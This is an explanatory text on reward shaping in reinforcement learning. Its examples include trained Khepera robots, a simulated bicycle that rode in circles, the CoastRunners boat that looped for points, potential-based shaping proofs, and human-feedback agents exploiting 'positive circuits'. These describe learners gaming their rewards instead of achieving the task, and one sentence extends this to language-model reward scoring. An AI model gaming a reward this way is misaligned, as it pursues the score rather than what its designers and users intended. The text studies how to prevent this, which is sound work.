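The Milan experiments grew into a general procedure for building trained robots. Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi (1996) named it Behavior Analysis and Training (BAT) and applied it to two mobile robots and a manipulator.

In the procedure Urzelai and colleagues outline, the designer first describes the robot, its environment and the task. The environment is included because behaviour is an interaction between the robot's body and its surroundings. Avoiding obstacles in an office, for example, takes different movements from avoiding scattered small objects. Next, the designer breaks the task into basic behaviours. No rule determines how far to break it down, and the designer can only judge this from experience, since grasping an object may be one basic action for one robot and a long sequence for another. The designer then adds any sensors or moving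 parts the behaviours need, and builds the modules and their connections, programming some and training others. At this stage the designer also chooses between modular and holistic shaping and writes the reinforcement program.

The last step is to assess the finished behaviour. If the robot does not meet the original requirements, the designer must find out whether poor learning or the wrong rewards caused the failure. Urzelai and colleagues consider this assessment more important than testing is for ordinary software. Learning responds to details of the world that are missing from any model and that the designer may not know about, so nobody can predict the controller's behaviour from the specification. A heavily trained controller can also be very hard to understand by examining its internal workings.

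The order of the two checks matters. The coordinator that chases lights during a noise would collect nearly all the reward available, so its failure would suggest a fault in the reinforcement program. A robot with a low score is harder to diagnose. Its learning has evidently failed, but the rewards may also be wrong, and the designer cannot observe what behavior they produce until some robot has learned to earn them.

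### Khepera: local rewards and an overall score

Urzelai and Floreano joined Dorigo and Colombetti in an experiment that handled the coordination problem differently. Each module still learned from immediate rewards, but evolution selected the connections between modules using a score for the robot's whole run.

The robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 millimetres across that weighs 70 grams. It has two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. It drove around an arena of 40 by 60 centimetres with a metal charging bar on one side and a light bulb above the bar. Its task was to keep moving as much and as long as possible, avoid obstacles and recharge periodically. To save time, the experimenters supplied power through a cable and simulated a battery that lasted about 200 actions.

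The controller began with four modules. The experimenters later added a gripper and two more modules to use it.

| Module | Programmed part | Learned part | Local reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander | Drive straight ahead | None | None |
| Obstacle avoidance | None | Choice of movement | +1 if proximity readings fall, −1 if they rise |
| Light following | Steer towards the light | None | None |
| Recharge | Stand still until the battery is full | None | None |
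| Object gripping | Sequence for picking up an object | Telling objects from walls | +1 if the gripper detects an object, −1 if not |
| Object releasing | Sequence for dropping an object | Telling walls from objects | The gripping reward with its sign reversed |

Every module also had an *activation network*, which combined sensor readings with signals from the other modules to produce a single number. At each time step, the module with the highest number took control of the motors, without a separate coordinator.

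The obstacle-avoidance module was a myopic learner. Its neural network had one output per wheel, which gave the probability of turning that wheel forward. If the output is 0.7 and the wheel turns forward, the algorithm shifts the output towards 1 after a reward, a gap of 0.3, and towards 0 after a punishment, a gap of 0.7. The algorithm thus treats the opposite of a punished action as correct, such as backward instead of forward or right instead of left. Backing away from a wall lowers the sensor readings, but turning may be better if the robot has to keep moving around.

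The reward depended only on whether the readings rose or fell, so a slight improvement received the same reward as a large one. The ranking condition allows coarse rewards, as long as the actions that share the highest reward are equally good. Here they might not be, since two moves away from a wall could receive the same reward even if one led into a corner.

The robot also could not earn +1 on every move, because a robot that keeps driving in a closed arena keeps approaching walls, and each approach raises the readings. The experimenters tracked the average reward over the last 30 actions and regarded 0.6 as good obstacle avoidance, which corresponds to 24 rewards and 6 punishments. Because the charger was on a wall, a controller trained on this reward alone would have learned to stay away from it, so another module had to take over at the right moment.

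To find connections that made this happen, the experimenters created 100 controllers at random and let a genetic algorithm evolve them for 40 generations. Each controller drove the physical robot for up to 300 actions, starting with a full battery. The process took about two days and needed no human intervention. After every action, the controller received a score of

Φ = V(1 − i), where V = |v_left + v_right| / (2v_max)

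Here v_left and v_right are the speeds of the two wheels, negative for backward, v_max is the maximum speed, and i is the highest proximity sensor reading, between 0 and 1. Driving straight at full speed in the open scores 1. Spinning on the spot scores 0, because the wheel speeds cancel. Driving straight at full speed with a proximity reading of 0.5 scores 0.5.

The formula does not include battery charge. A robot standing at the charger scores 0 because its wheels are still, so a myopic learner trained on Φ would drive away. But the genetic algorithm compared controllers by their total score over a whole run, and a robot that recharged could go on collecting points after its first 200 actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a controller could reach only about 0.5 without recharging. Some controllers learned to recharge within a few generations but still scored low because they spent much of their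 time against the walls. After 25 generations, the best had passed 0.70, and controllers above that level coordinated all four modules and performed the task properly.

The overall score was still a proxy, because it did not measure how much of the arena the robot covered. A robot that could run one wheel at full speed and the other at 60 percent would score 0.8 for every action while circling in the middle, away from the walls. The designers' choice of modules helped to prevent this, since Wander only drove straight.

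Urzelai and colleagues estimate that building in some knowledge of the task made adaptation almost ten times as fast as in experiments where evolution started from scratch. Studley (2005) took another approach, extending a later classifier system, XCS, so that a real robot learned optimal behaviour on a simple task in hours. Other researchers had reported that evolution took a week on a similar problem.

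### Picking up objects

In the second stage, the robot had to collect small objects and drop them outside the arena while still avoiding obstacles and recharging. Its new gripper had a light beam between the two fingers to detect objects. The robot learned by trial and error to distinguish objects from walls by the pattern of its infrared readings. It turned towards whatever it had found, lowered the gripper and received a reward of +1 if the beam detected an object or −1 if it did not.

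The experimenters resumed evolution from the last generation of the first stage. They protected the old connections from change and evolved only the new ones. Each controller received an additional 0.5 points for gripping an object and 1 point for releasing it outside. Robots did not pass on what they learned about objects and walls through their genes, so every new controller had to learn to tell them apart again from its inherited starting point. Urzelai and colleagues thought that passing on the learned values might speed up the process but could also trap it in a poor solution.

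Early controllers pushed the objects against the walls, where the gripper could not reach them. Someone would have had to keep putting them back, so the experimenters used virtual objects. They recorded the sensor readings that a real object produced and replayed them to the robot at random places. About 15 generations later, the best controllers could do the whole task.

This substitution made it possible for training scores to exceed those of any real run, because virtual objects appeared without regard to the robot's path and never ran out. With real objects, a robot could pick up at most five in 300 actions, for a score of about 8. The experimenters therefore also tested the best controller of the final generation with eight real objects. In 225 actions, the robot picked up five and released them outside the arena. Its battery ran low while it was carrying the third, and it went to recharge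 with the object still in its gripper, avoiding another object on the way.

### Larger objects

Finally, the experimenters replaced the 10-millimetre objects with objects 25 millimetres in diameter and let the same controller continue. The larger objects produced different infrared patterns, and the robot sometimes confused the objects with walls. The gripping module's average reward fell and then recovered as the module learned the new patterns. The other modules and the connections did not need to change, and the experimenters did not run any more evolution.

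The module could relearn because the change affected its guesses but left the reward correct. The robot guessed from infrared readings taken before it lowered the gripper, and these readings depend on an object's size. The reward came after the attempt, from the beam between the gripper's fingers. A 25-millimetre object still interrupted the beam and a wall still did not, so every wrong guess earned −1 and every right one +1, as before. But in the corridor, the new wall made the reward itself wrong, so further learning from that reward would not have helped.

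Urzelai and colleagues measured the recovery by the gripping module's own rewards, which shows whether the module learned the responses that the beam rewarded. They did not report how many large objects the robot carried out of the arena, which would have tested the task goal. The experiment also involved only one controller and one change of size. The design allowed a module to switch on its learning when its performance fell below a threshold. In this test the threshold was 100 percent correct responses, so learning was already running almost all the time and the robot did not have to detect that its environment had changed.

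Other changes could have made the beam misleading. A transparent object might let the light through, so the robot would receive −1 for correctly choosing to pick it up. If the owner began to want only small objects, the robot would still receive +1 for picking up a large one, and the gripping module would learn to collect large objects the owner no longer wanted.

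## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

The Khepera's obstacle-avoidance module learned from each reward separately. A far-sighted learner adds up the rewards of a whole run, and the total can be higher for the wrong run even if each reward favours the right action. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe running into this problem while training a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal.

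Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing half of the work for a Danish magazine. At each time step, the learner received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side, as a cyclist does in a fast bend. Unlike a real bicycle, the simulated one had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the bicycle harder to ride.

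The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, and the mistake that caused the fall could have happened many steps earlier. The learning algorithm, a relative of Q-learning called Sarsa(λ), handles this delay by keeping a *trace* for each action in each state. The trace grows when the learner takes that action in that state, then fades. After a fall, each action gets blame in proportion to its trace. Randløv gives about 35 time steps as a typical half-life, so an action taken 35 steps before the fall gets half as much blame as one taken at the last moment.

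The longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Randløv stopped training once the learner could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average across 40 learners. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, gives a higher figure of 1,700 practice rides for Randløv and Alstrøm's approach, and says the learner still could not ride in a straight line. His count probably includes learning to ride to the goal as well as to balance.

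### Riding towards the goal

A punishment for falling gives the learner no reason to ride anywhere in particular. Rewarding only arrival would hardly have helped at first, because a bicycle that falls within 7 metres will not reach a distant goal by luck. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal, but did not punish it for riding away, so the bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

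A circle centred on the goal would have earned the bicycle nothing for progress, since every point on it is equally far from the goal, though some later accounts place the circles around the goal. On a circle that does not enclose the goal, the bicycle approaches the goal for part of each lap and retreats for the rest. If the radius is 30 metres, each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away again. With a reward for each metre of approach and no penalty for retreat, the bicycle is rewarded for 60 metres of approach on every lap, and it can ride as many laps as time allows.

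A bicycle heading straight for the goal collects reward about three times as fast as one that circles, but only until it arrives. Circling yields more reward only if the ride can continue long after that and the learner gives enough weight to the later rewards. If the goal was distant and later rewards were heavily discounted, riding straight would have yielded more, and the circling would have been at least partly a failure to learn. A steady circle is also physically stable, so a learner that can barely balance is likely to discover it early.

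OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race in which there is less doubt about which failure occurred. OpenAI used the video game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its movement to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

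According to OpenAI, this was also more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. The learner had learned what the score rewarded, so the fault lay in the score. OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race, or having people evaluate whole runs. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that this could fail too. For example, if most racing games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, a learner might wrongly treat it as unimportant in a new setting with higher stakes.

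### The price of a loop

The five-cell corridor shows how much a learner can gain from such a loop. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for every move closer to the goal and 0 for any other action. This reward meets the ranking condition in every cell, so a myopic learner walks straight to the goal.

A far-sighted learner that does the same gets a return of

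1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

It can do better by stopping in cell 1, one cell short of the goal, and shuttling between cells 1 and 2. After the first three moves, it then earns 1 on every second move:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + 0 + 0.531 + … = 6.16

The trainer can make arrival worthwhile by adding a bonus for entering the goal. The robot enters on its fourth move, so a bonus of B adds 0.729B to the return from walking straight there. This route becomes the better one when 0.729B exceeds the difference of 2.72, so B must be greater than 3.74.

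The arrival reward of 10 from the original corridor would be enough to stop the shuttling. But the necessary bonus rises quickly as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 48.7, so a reward of 10 would no longer be enough. Without discounting, no finite bonus is enough if the run can go on forever. A trainer who fixed the problem at one discount factor could bring it back by raising the discount factor later, without changing the rewards.

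The same thing can happen when a person praises steps forward and ignores steps back, when a reward function learned from people's preferences gives points for progress, or when a program adds up scores for the steps of a language model's work.

The obvious fix, a penalty of 1 for each move away from the goal, removes the gain from some round trips but not others. If the robot in cell 1 steps back and returns, it now gets −1 + 0.9, a loss of 0.1. But if the robot in cell 4 steps forward and then back, it gets 1 − 0.9, a gain of 0.1, because discounting slightly reduces the later penalty. Walking to the goal is still the best policy in this corridor, but in another environment the gain from round trips could affect the learner's choice.

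### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng and colleagues found a form of extra reward that removes this profit completely. The designer first gives every state a score, called its *potential* and written Φ(s). The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *potential-based shaping*, the learner trains on the task reward plus F. The potential can be any function of the state, so the designer can use it to express a guess about which states are good.

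In the corridor, a natural guess is that states closer to the goal are better. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it runs from −4 in cell 4 to 0 at the goal, and the extra rewards are these:

| Cell | Right | Stay | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

A robot in cell 4 that steps forward and back gets 1.3 − 0.54, or 0.76. It gets the same total if it stands still for two steps, because 0.4 + 0.36 is also 0.76.

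The same is true of any route. Suppose the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state the robot passes through appears twice, once with a plus sign when the robot enters it and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, and after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

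If the discount factor is below 1 and the potential has finite limits, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. It is also zero if the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, such as the goal in the corridor. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started but not on what it did. From cell 4 it is 4 for every route:

| Route from cell 4 | Return from 1 for moving closer, 0 otherwise | Return from potential-based reward | Return from 10 for arrival |
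|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3.44 | 4 | 7.29 |
| Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 | 6.16 | 4 | 0 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Since the potential-based reward gives each route the same total, the arrival reward alone decides which is best.

This also proves that shaping keeps the optimal policy in general. It lowers the Q\* of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the total extra reward is the same whatever happens. A potential based on a bad guess doesn't change the optimal policy either. If the designer mistakenly used plus the distance, every route from cell 4 would have a total extra reward of −4, and walking to the goal would still be best.

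Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form. They also gave methods for building potentials from distances or subgoals. A potential based on subgoals rises when the learner completes a stage of the task and falls when the learner undoes one, so the learner gains nothing by repeating a stage.

DeepMind (2020) explained the boat race the same way, describing the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. A potential-based version could use the number of targets that are down as the potential. Each hit would raise the potential and each reappearing target would lower it, so circling in the lagoon would earn no more than waiting there. But this would not make the boat finish the race. By OpenAI's account, the boat was trained on the points for targets, so the designer would also need to add a reward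 for finishing.

### Why other forms are riskier

Apart from rescaling, Ng and colleagues' form is the only change to the rewards that is sure to keep the best policy in every environment. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes on the result, states that the proof allows the environment's transitions, meaning which states follow which actions, to be anything.

To see why, suppose an extra reward gives every route from the same state s the same discounted total, T(s). The first step and the rest of the route must add up to T(s), so the extra reward for a step from s to s′ has to be T(s) − γT(s′). This is Ng and colleagues' formula with Φ equal to −T. An extra reward of any other form must therefore give different totals to two routes from some state. If an environment has only those two routes, and the task reward favours the one with the lower extra total by less than the difference between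 the totals, the learner will choose the wrong route.

Under the theorem, other extra rewards can still be safe in some environments. In the corridor at a discount factor of 0.9, for example, giving 1 for each move closer is safe when arrival earns 10, even though the reward is not potential-based. A designer can check this if they know the corridor's layout, the arrival reward and the discount factor, but not if they know only that the robot should get closer to something.

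Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extended the result by describing every change to the rewards that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. There are many more of these than potential-based changes, because each only has to keep the same actions best in that one environment. But to know whether a change qualifies, the designer must already know which actions are best in the long run.

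### Making a myopic learner optimal

Shaping can do more than leave the optimal policy alone. If the designer sets each state's potential to its optimal value V\*(s), the shaped reward for an action averages

E[r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where r is the task reward and s′ is the next state. The right-hand side is the action's advantage, which meets the ranking condition, so a myopic learner trained on this reward acts optimally.

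In the corridor, V\* is 7.29 in cell 4, 8.10 in cell 3, 9 in cell 2, 10 in cell 1 and 0 at the goal, where the run ends. Moving right from cell 4 earns no task reward, and its shaped reward is 0.9 × 8.10 − 7.29, or 0. Staying in cell 4 earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 7.29, or −0.73. Entering the goal from cell 1 earns 10 + 0 − 10, again 0. With this potential, the shaped reward at every step reflects the distant 10 points, so the robot no longer has to look ahead.

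Designers rarely know V\*, but an approximate value can be enough. Suppose every potential is within ε of the true optimal value. When the learner compares two actions, Φ(s) is the same for both, so only errors in the potentials of the next states can distort the comparison, by at most 2γε. In the corridor, the smallest gap between the best action and the next best is 0.73, in cell 4. A myopic learner will therefore take the shortest route if the designer's estimates are all within 0.4 of the true values.

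How far ahead the learner looks becomes important when the estimates are worse. In the corridor with a wall across it, minus the straight-line distance is a poor potential. From cell 4, it gives an extra reward of 1.3 for stepping towards the wall and 0.29 for entering the side passage that leads to the goal, so a myopic learner goes to the wall. For a far-sighted learner, shaping raises all the Q\* values in cell 4 by 4, giving 8.78 for the step towards the wall and 9.90 for the passage. The passage is still better by 1.12, the same margin as without shaping.

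Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only for learners that maximise the return with the same discount factor used in F. For a myopic learner, no later terms cancel the first one, so the ranking condition still applies.

### The same thing as a better starting guess

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, in Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as raising the initial estimates for each state s by Φ(s).

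Two such learners, one *shaped* and one *plain*, change their estimates by the same amounts if they have the same experience and each of the plain learner's estimates starts higher by the potential of its state. After a step from s to s′, the shaped learner's target is the task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus γ times its best estimate in s′. That best estimate is lower than the plain learner's by Φ(s′), so the two γΦ(s′) terms cancel and the shaped learner's target is lower than the plain learner's by Φ(s). Its old estimate was lower by the same amount, so both learners make the same change and their estimates still differ by Φ(s) after every step.

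This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners will behave alike throughout if they choose actions by comparing the actions' estimates. Such learners include those that always take the action with the highest estimate and those that sometimes take a random action instead.

Sutton and Barto advised putting knowledge about how to solve a task into the initial value estimates and reserving the reward for the goal. Potential-based shaping follows this advice even though it seems to reward a means to the goal, because it has the same effect as setting initial value estimates that further experience can correct. A plain reward of 1 for every move closer to the goal is not equivalent to any initial estimates, because the robot receives it again each time it repeats the move.

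Because of this equivalence, a designer who keeps the estimates in a table can set their starting values instead of changing the reward. With a neural network, one update changes the estimates for many states at once, and the designer cannot simply write a chosen value into each state. Adding a fixed potential to the network's output has the same effect as a starting table, but reward shaping is often easier to add to an existing program.

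### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation depends on what happens at the end of a run. Suppose a bicycle's potential is the number of metres by which it has come closer to the goal, with no discounting. If the bicycle gains 90 metres and then falls over, the learner gets 90 points for a failed attempt unless the designer corrects for this. The learner might even choose a fast ride that ends in a fall instead of a slower one that stays upright.

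The remedy is to set the potential to 0 whenever a run ends, whether the bicycle falls or arrives. A fall then subtracts 90 points, which cancels the earlier gain. Reaching a goal 100 metres away likewise subtracts 100 points. The extra rewards in every ride therefore add up to 0, so the separate rewards for falling and arriving decide which ride is better. If a trainer stops a run only to save time, however, the learner should estimate the value of the last state as if the run had continued.

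A potential that changes during training causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot enters cell 3 when its potential is −3, and the designer lowers the potential to −5 before the robot leaves. If the next reward subtracts −5 instead of −3, the robot gets 2 points that no earlier term cancels. A robot that could trigger such revisions could collect those points repeatedly. The terms still cancel if the program stores the potential it used on entry and subtracts the same number on exit. But the equivalence to a starting table no longer holds, because a table filled in before training cannot include later revisions.

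The guarantee also covers only the best policy under the shaped reward, not the policy a learner has found when training stops. In the corridor with a wall, the shaped reward gives 0.3 for every step that the robot spends pushing against the wall, and −0.6 for turning back to cell 4. Until the robot first reaches the goal, its estimates don't reflect the 10 points for arriving. If it mostly chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it will spend much of its early training at the wall. Enough random moves will eventually take it through the passage, and the arrival reward can then correct its estimates. If training stops before this happens, the robot will still be pushing against the wall, even though its reward has the right optimal policy.

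In the open corridor, the same potential guides the robot in the right direction and can prevent most of its early wandering. A designer can be sure that a potential will not change which policy is best, but the potential will speed up learning only if the designer guesses well.

### Adjusting the weight of a designer's reward

Some useful knowledge is hard to express as a potential. For example, a designer may want to reward smooth steering, which depends on the learner's actions and not only on the state it reaches. Recent bicycle controllers still learn from a sum of several rewards. One, trained on a reward that combined stability, accurate tracking and smooth control, kept its bicycle balanced for more than 30 minutes.

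The designer then has to decide how large each reward should be. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 10 for arrival, shuttling yields more total discounted reward than arriving if the reward for each move closer is 1. The straight route becomes the best one if that reward is below about 0.2. A much smaller reward would be safer still, but it would give a robot that has not yet found the goal less to learn from. In a real task, nobody can calculate in advance the limit below which the straight route is best.

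Some methods adjust this weight during training. They track the task reward separately from the designer's extra reward, and if pursuing the extra reward reduces the task reward, they give the extra reward less weight. Researchers have tried this in simulated locomotion, helicopter and manipulation tasks. The resulting controllers completed the tasks more often than controllers trained on the designer's rewards alone, even when those rewards were badly designed.

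Another approach is to start with a simpler reward and introduce the full one later. A walking robot penalized for using energy from the start may learn to stand still before it learns that walking earns more reward. If the penalty begins only after the robot can walk, standing still would lose it the reward it already gets from walking.

Methods that adjust the weight on progress need some task reward to measure. A bicycle that cannot yet ride more than 7 metres earns nothing for arrival at either a high or a low weight, so comparing the two gives no reason to change the weight. A potential can help then because it does not depend on evidence from successful rides. Once the bicycle sometimes reaches the goal, its arrivals can show whether an extra reward is helping or the bicycle has started to earn it by riding in circles.

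## People as trainers: approval read as reward

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bicycle's reward as a formula, so anyone who suspected a loop could calculate what it would earn. When a person instead watches a learner and presses a button for "good" or "bad", there is no such formula, and the learner's designer must decide what the presses mean. The designer must also decide whether the learner should try to please the person with its next action or collect as much approval as it can over time.

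### Training by button press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that lets people train an agent without writing code. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to give positive feedback or another to give negative feedback. From this feedback, TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

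The program learns this function by *supervised learning*, which means fitting a model to labelled examples. After a press, it compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It leaves the model unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

In a fast task, it is unclear which move a trainer's press was about. People need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, and in one of Knox and Stone's tasks the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER divides the credit from each press among the recent moves, according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. For that task, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely, so a move that fell entirely within this window got 37.5 percent of the credit (0.15/0.4).

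TAMER is myopic by design, with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the trainer has already solved the credit assignment problem. Suppose a trainer praises the robot at the frosted glass for its first step into the shadow because that step leads to the lamp. The praise already accounts for the lamp, so a robot that added the praise it expected for later steps would count the lamp again for each one.

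By the ranking condition, a TAMER agent will act optimally if its predictions of the trainer's feedback rank the actions in each state in the same order as Q\*. But it will repeat the trainer's mistakes, because that feedback is its only information about the task.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and nineteen used it to train a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth between two hills. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while a Sarsa(λ) learner that Knox and Stone had tried cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. In the car task, the TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) learner for the first five runs and about as well afterwards.

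The best Tetris programs that learned without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

### When the learner adds up the praise

Other researchers had trained agents by treating human feedback as an ordinary reward and maximising the return. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that they had all used unusually short horizons. Discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, but several of these projects used 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99 with 5-millisecond steps, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 percent of its value.

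Knox and Stone suspected that longer horizons fail because people praise more than they punish. They checked records from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive feedback than negative, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear 10 lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

This habit causes trouble in an *episodic* task, where a run ends when the agent reaches the goal. If some loop of moves brings more praise than punishment, which Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*, an agent can repeat it indefinitely, as the bicycle did. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per move is worth about 50. Reaching the goal ends the praise, so a far-sighted agent has a reason to avoid it.

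Their first test used the feedback models of the 19 people who had trained the car. A new learner treated each model as a reward function and practised for 4,000 runs at each of 15 discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, it performed the task as badly as possible with all 19 models, and at 0.99 with 18 of them. With every model, it collected more predicted praise per run at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at a discount factor of 1, each from a different model, and all five were going round in circles. These agents had learned what the feedback rewarded, so more practice would not have helped.

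But the trainers had given that feedback to myopic agents, and might have changed it if they had seen the car circling. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route took 19 moves, and training stopped after five arrivals or 300 moves.

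The robot used VI-TAMER, which learns to predict feedback as TAMER does, then plans ahead using the predictions as rewards. It updated the value of every cell about 40 times between moves, so it nearly always followed the best plan for the feedback it had received. If it failed, the likely cause was the goal of maximising total feedback rather than poor learning.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned participants to five discount factors. After removing unusable records, they had 10 trainers at 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. A significantly smaller share of robots reached the goal five times at 0.9 and at 1 than at 0, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The groups were small, but the result agrees with the car experiment.

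Some trainers did adapt their feedback. At a discount factor of 0, all ten trainers gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key worked. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that did.

Adapting was often not enough to prevent positive circuits. Knox and Stone searched the 42 feedback models and found at least one such circuit in 35 of them, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. Their earlier paper on the same experiment, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, gives a lower share, 66.7 percent. The later article gives that figure as the share of trainers who praised more than they punished, so Knox and Stone may have confused the two figures in the earlier paper.

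### A task that never ends

A trainer could remove every positive circuit by giving only punishment, since the robot would then hurry to the goal to make it stop. But the robot would have the same incentive to end the run in any other way. Knox and Stone instead made the task *continuing*. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept receiving feedback, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise.

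The corridor shows why this can work. With a reward of 1 for every move closer to the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal earned 3.44 and shuttling back and forth just short of it earned 6.16. If the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, walking earns 1 on every move, for a return of 10, while shuttling still earns 6.16. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy collects that amount on every step. A trainer who is equally generous at every step therefore does no harm to a robot that plans well.

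Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The robot reached the goal five times for 14 of 20 trainers at a discount factor of 0.9, for 19 of 23 at 0.99 and for 12 of 23 at 1. The success rate no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. The lower rate at 1 is expected because, without discounting, every policy that keeps earning praise has an infinite return.

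Looking ahead also helped some robots when Knox and Stone blocked the successful robots' shortest route with an obstacle two cells from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of the 19 robots found another way within 100 moves, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at lower discount factors. The feedback had taught the myopic robots which move to make in each cell, which was not enough once the route changed. Some of the far-sighted robots had evidently also learned that the goal was worth reaching. When Knox and Stone started the robots from each of ten cells off the shortest route, 18 of the 19 robots at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten.

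### Larger tasks and ways to fail

VI-TAMER can update every cell between moves only because the maze is small. In a large task, a learner has to concentrate its updates on the states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone tested such a learner in the continuing maze at a discount factor of 0.99. It planned by simulating 40-move routes from its current position and took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

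They suspect praise was again the cause. All values start at 0, and the feedback is mostly positive, so it raises the values of the cells the learner updates. The nearby cells soon look better than distant ones still at 0, so the robot stays close to where it has been. The trainer then has no chance to praise it near the goal. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since many distant cells still had their starting value.

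For this learner, a continuing task was not clearly better than an episodic one. After completing a perfect run, robots relapsed in 4 of 11 cases in the continuing task and 7 of 9 in the episodic one, but with so few robots the difference could be chance. In the car task, where the learner also favoured nearby states, making the task continuing shortened the average run by 153 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, but performance was still far worse than at lower discount factors.

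Knox and Stone then added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was, and told 59 trainers to keep the robot out of it. In the episodic version, falling in ended the run. A trainer who only punished would now teach a far-sighted robot to jump into the pit, because that was the quickest way to end the punishment.

VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best on every measure, and it succeeded in reaching the goal ten times far more often than VI-TAMER in the episodic version. The episodic learner that favoured nearby cells also succeeded in this more often than episodic VI-TAMER. A weaker planner can do better at the task when total reward is the wrong thing to maximise. Knox and Stone think this learner did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits.

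Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications because large tasks force a learner to favour nearby states. They consider far-sighted learning more promising for future research, since a myopic learner leaves the trainer to correct every move.

### Rewarding or telling

Trainers might leave loops in their feedback because they do not intend it as something to collect. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways a teacher might expect a learner to interpret feedback. The learner could treat praise as a reward and maximise the total, or treat it as a message that the last action was correct.

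Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer article from 2019, describe the second learner with Bayes' rule. It considers each policy π that the teacher might want and calculates how probable the policy is after the feedback so far:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

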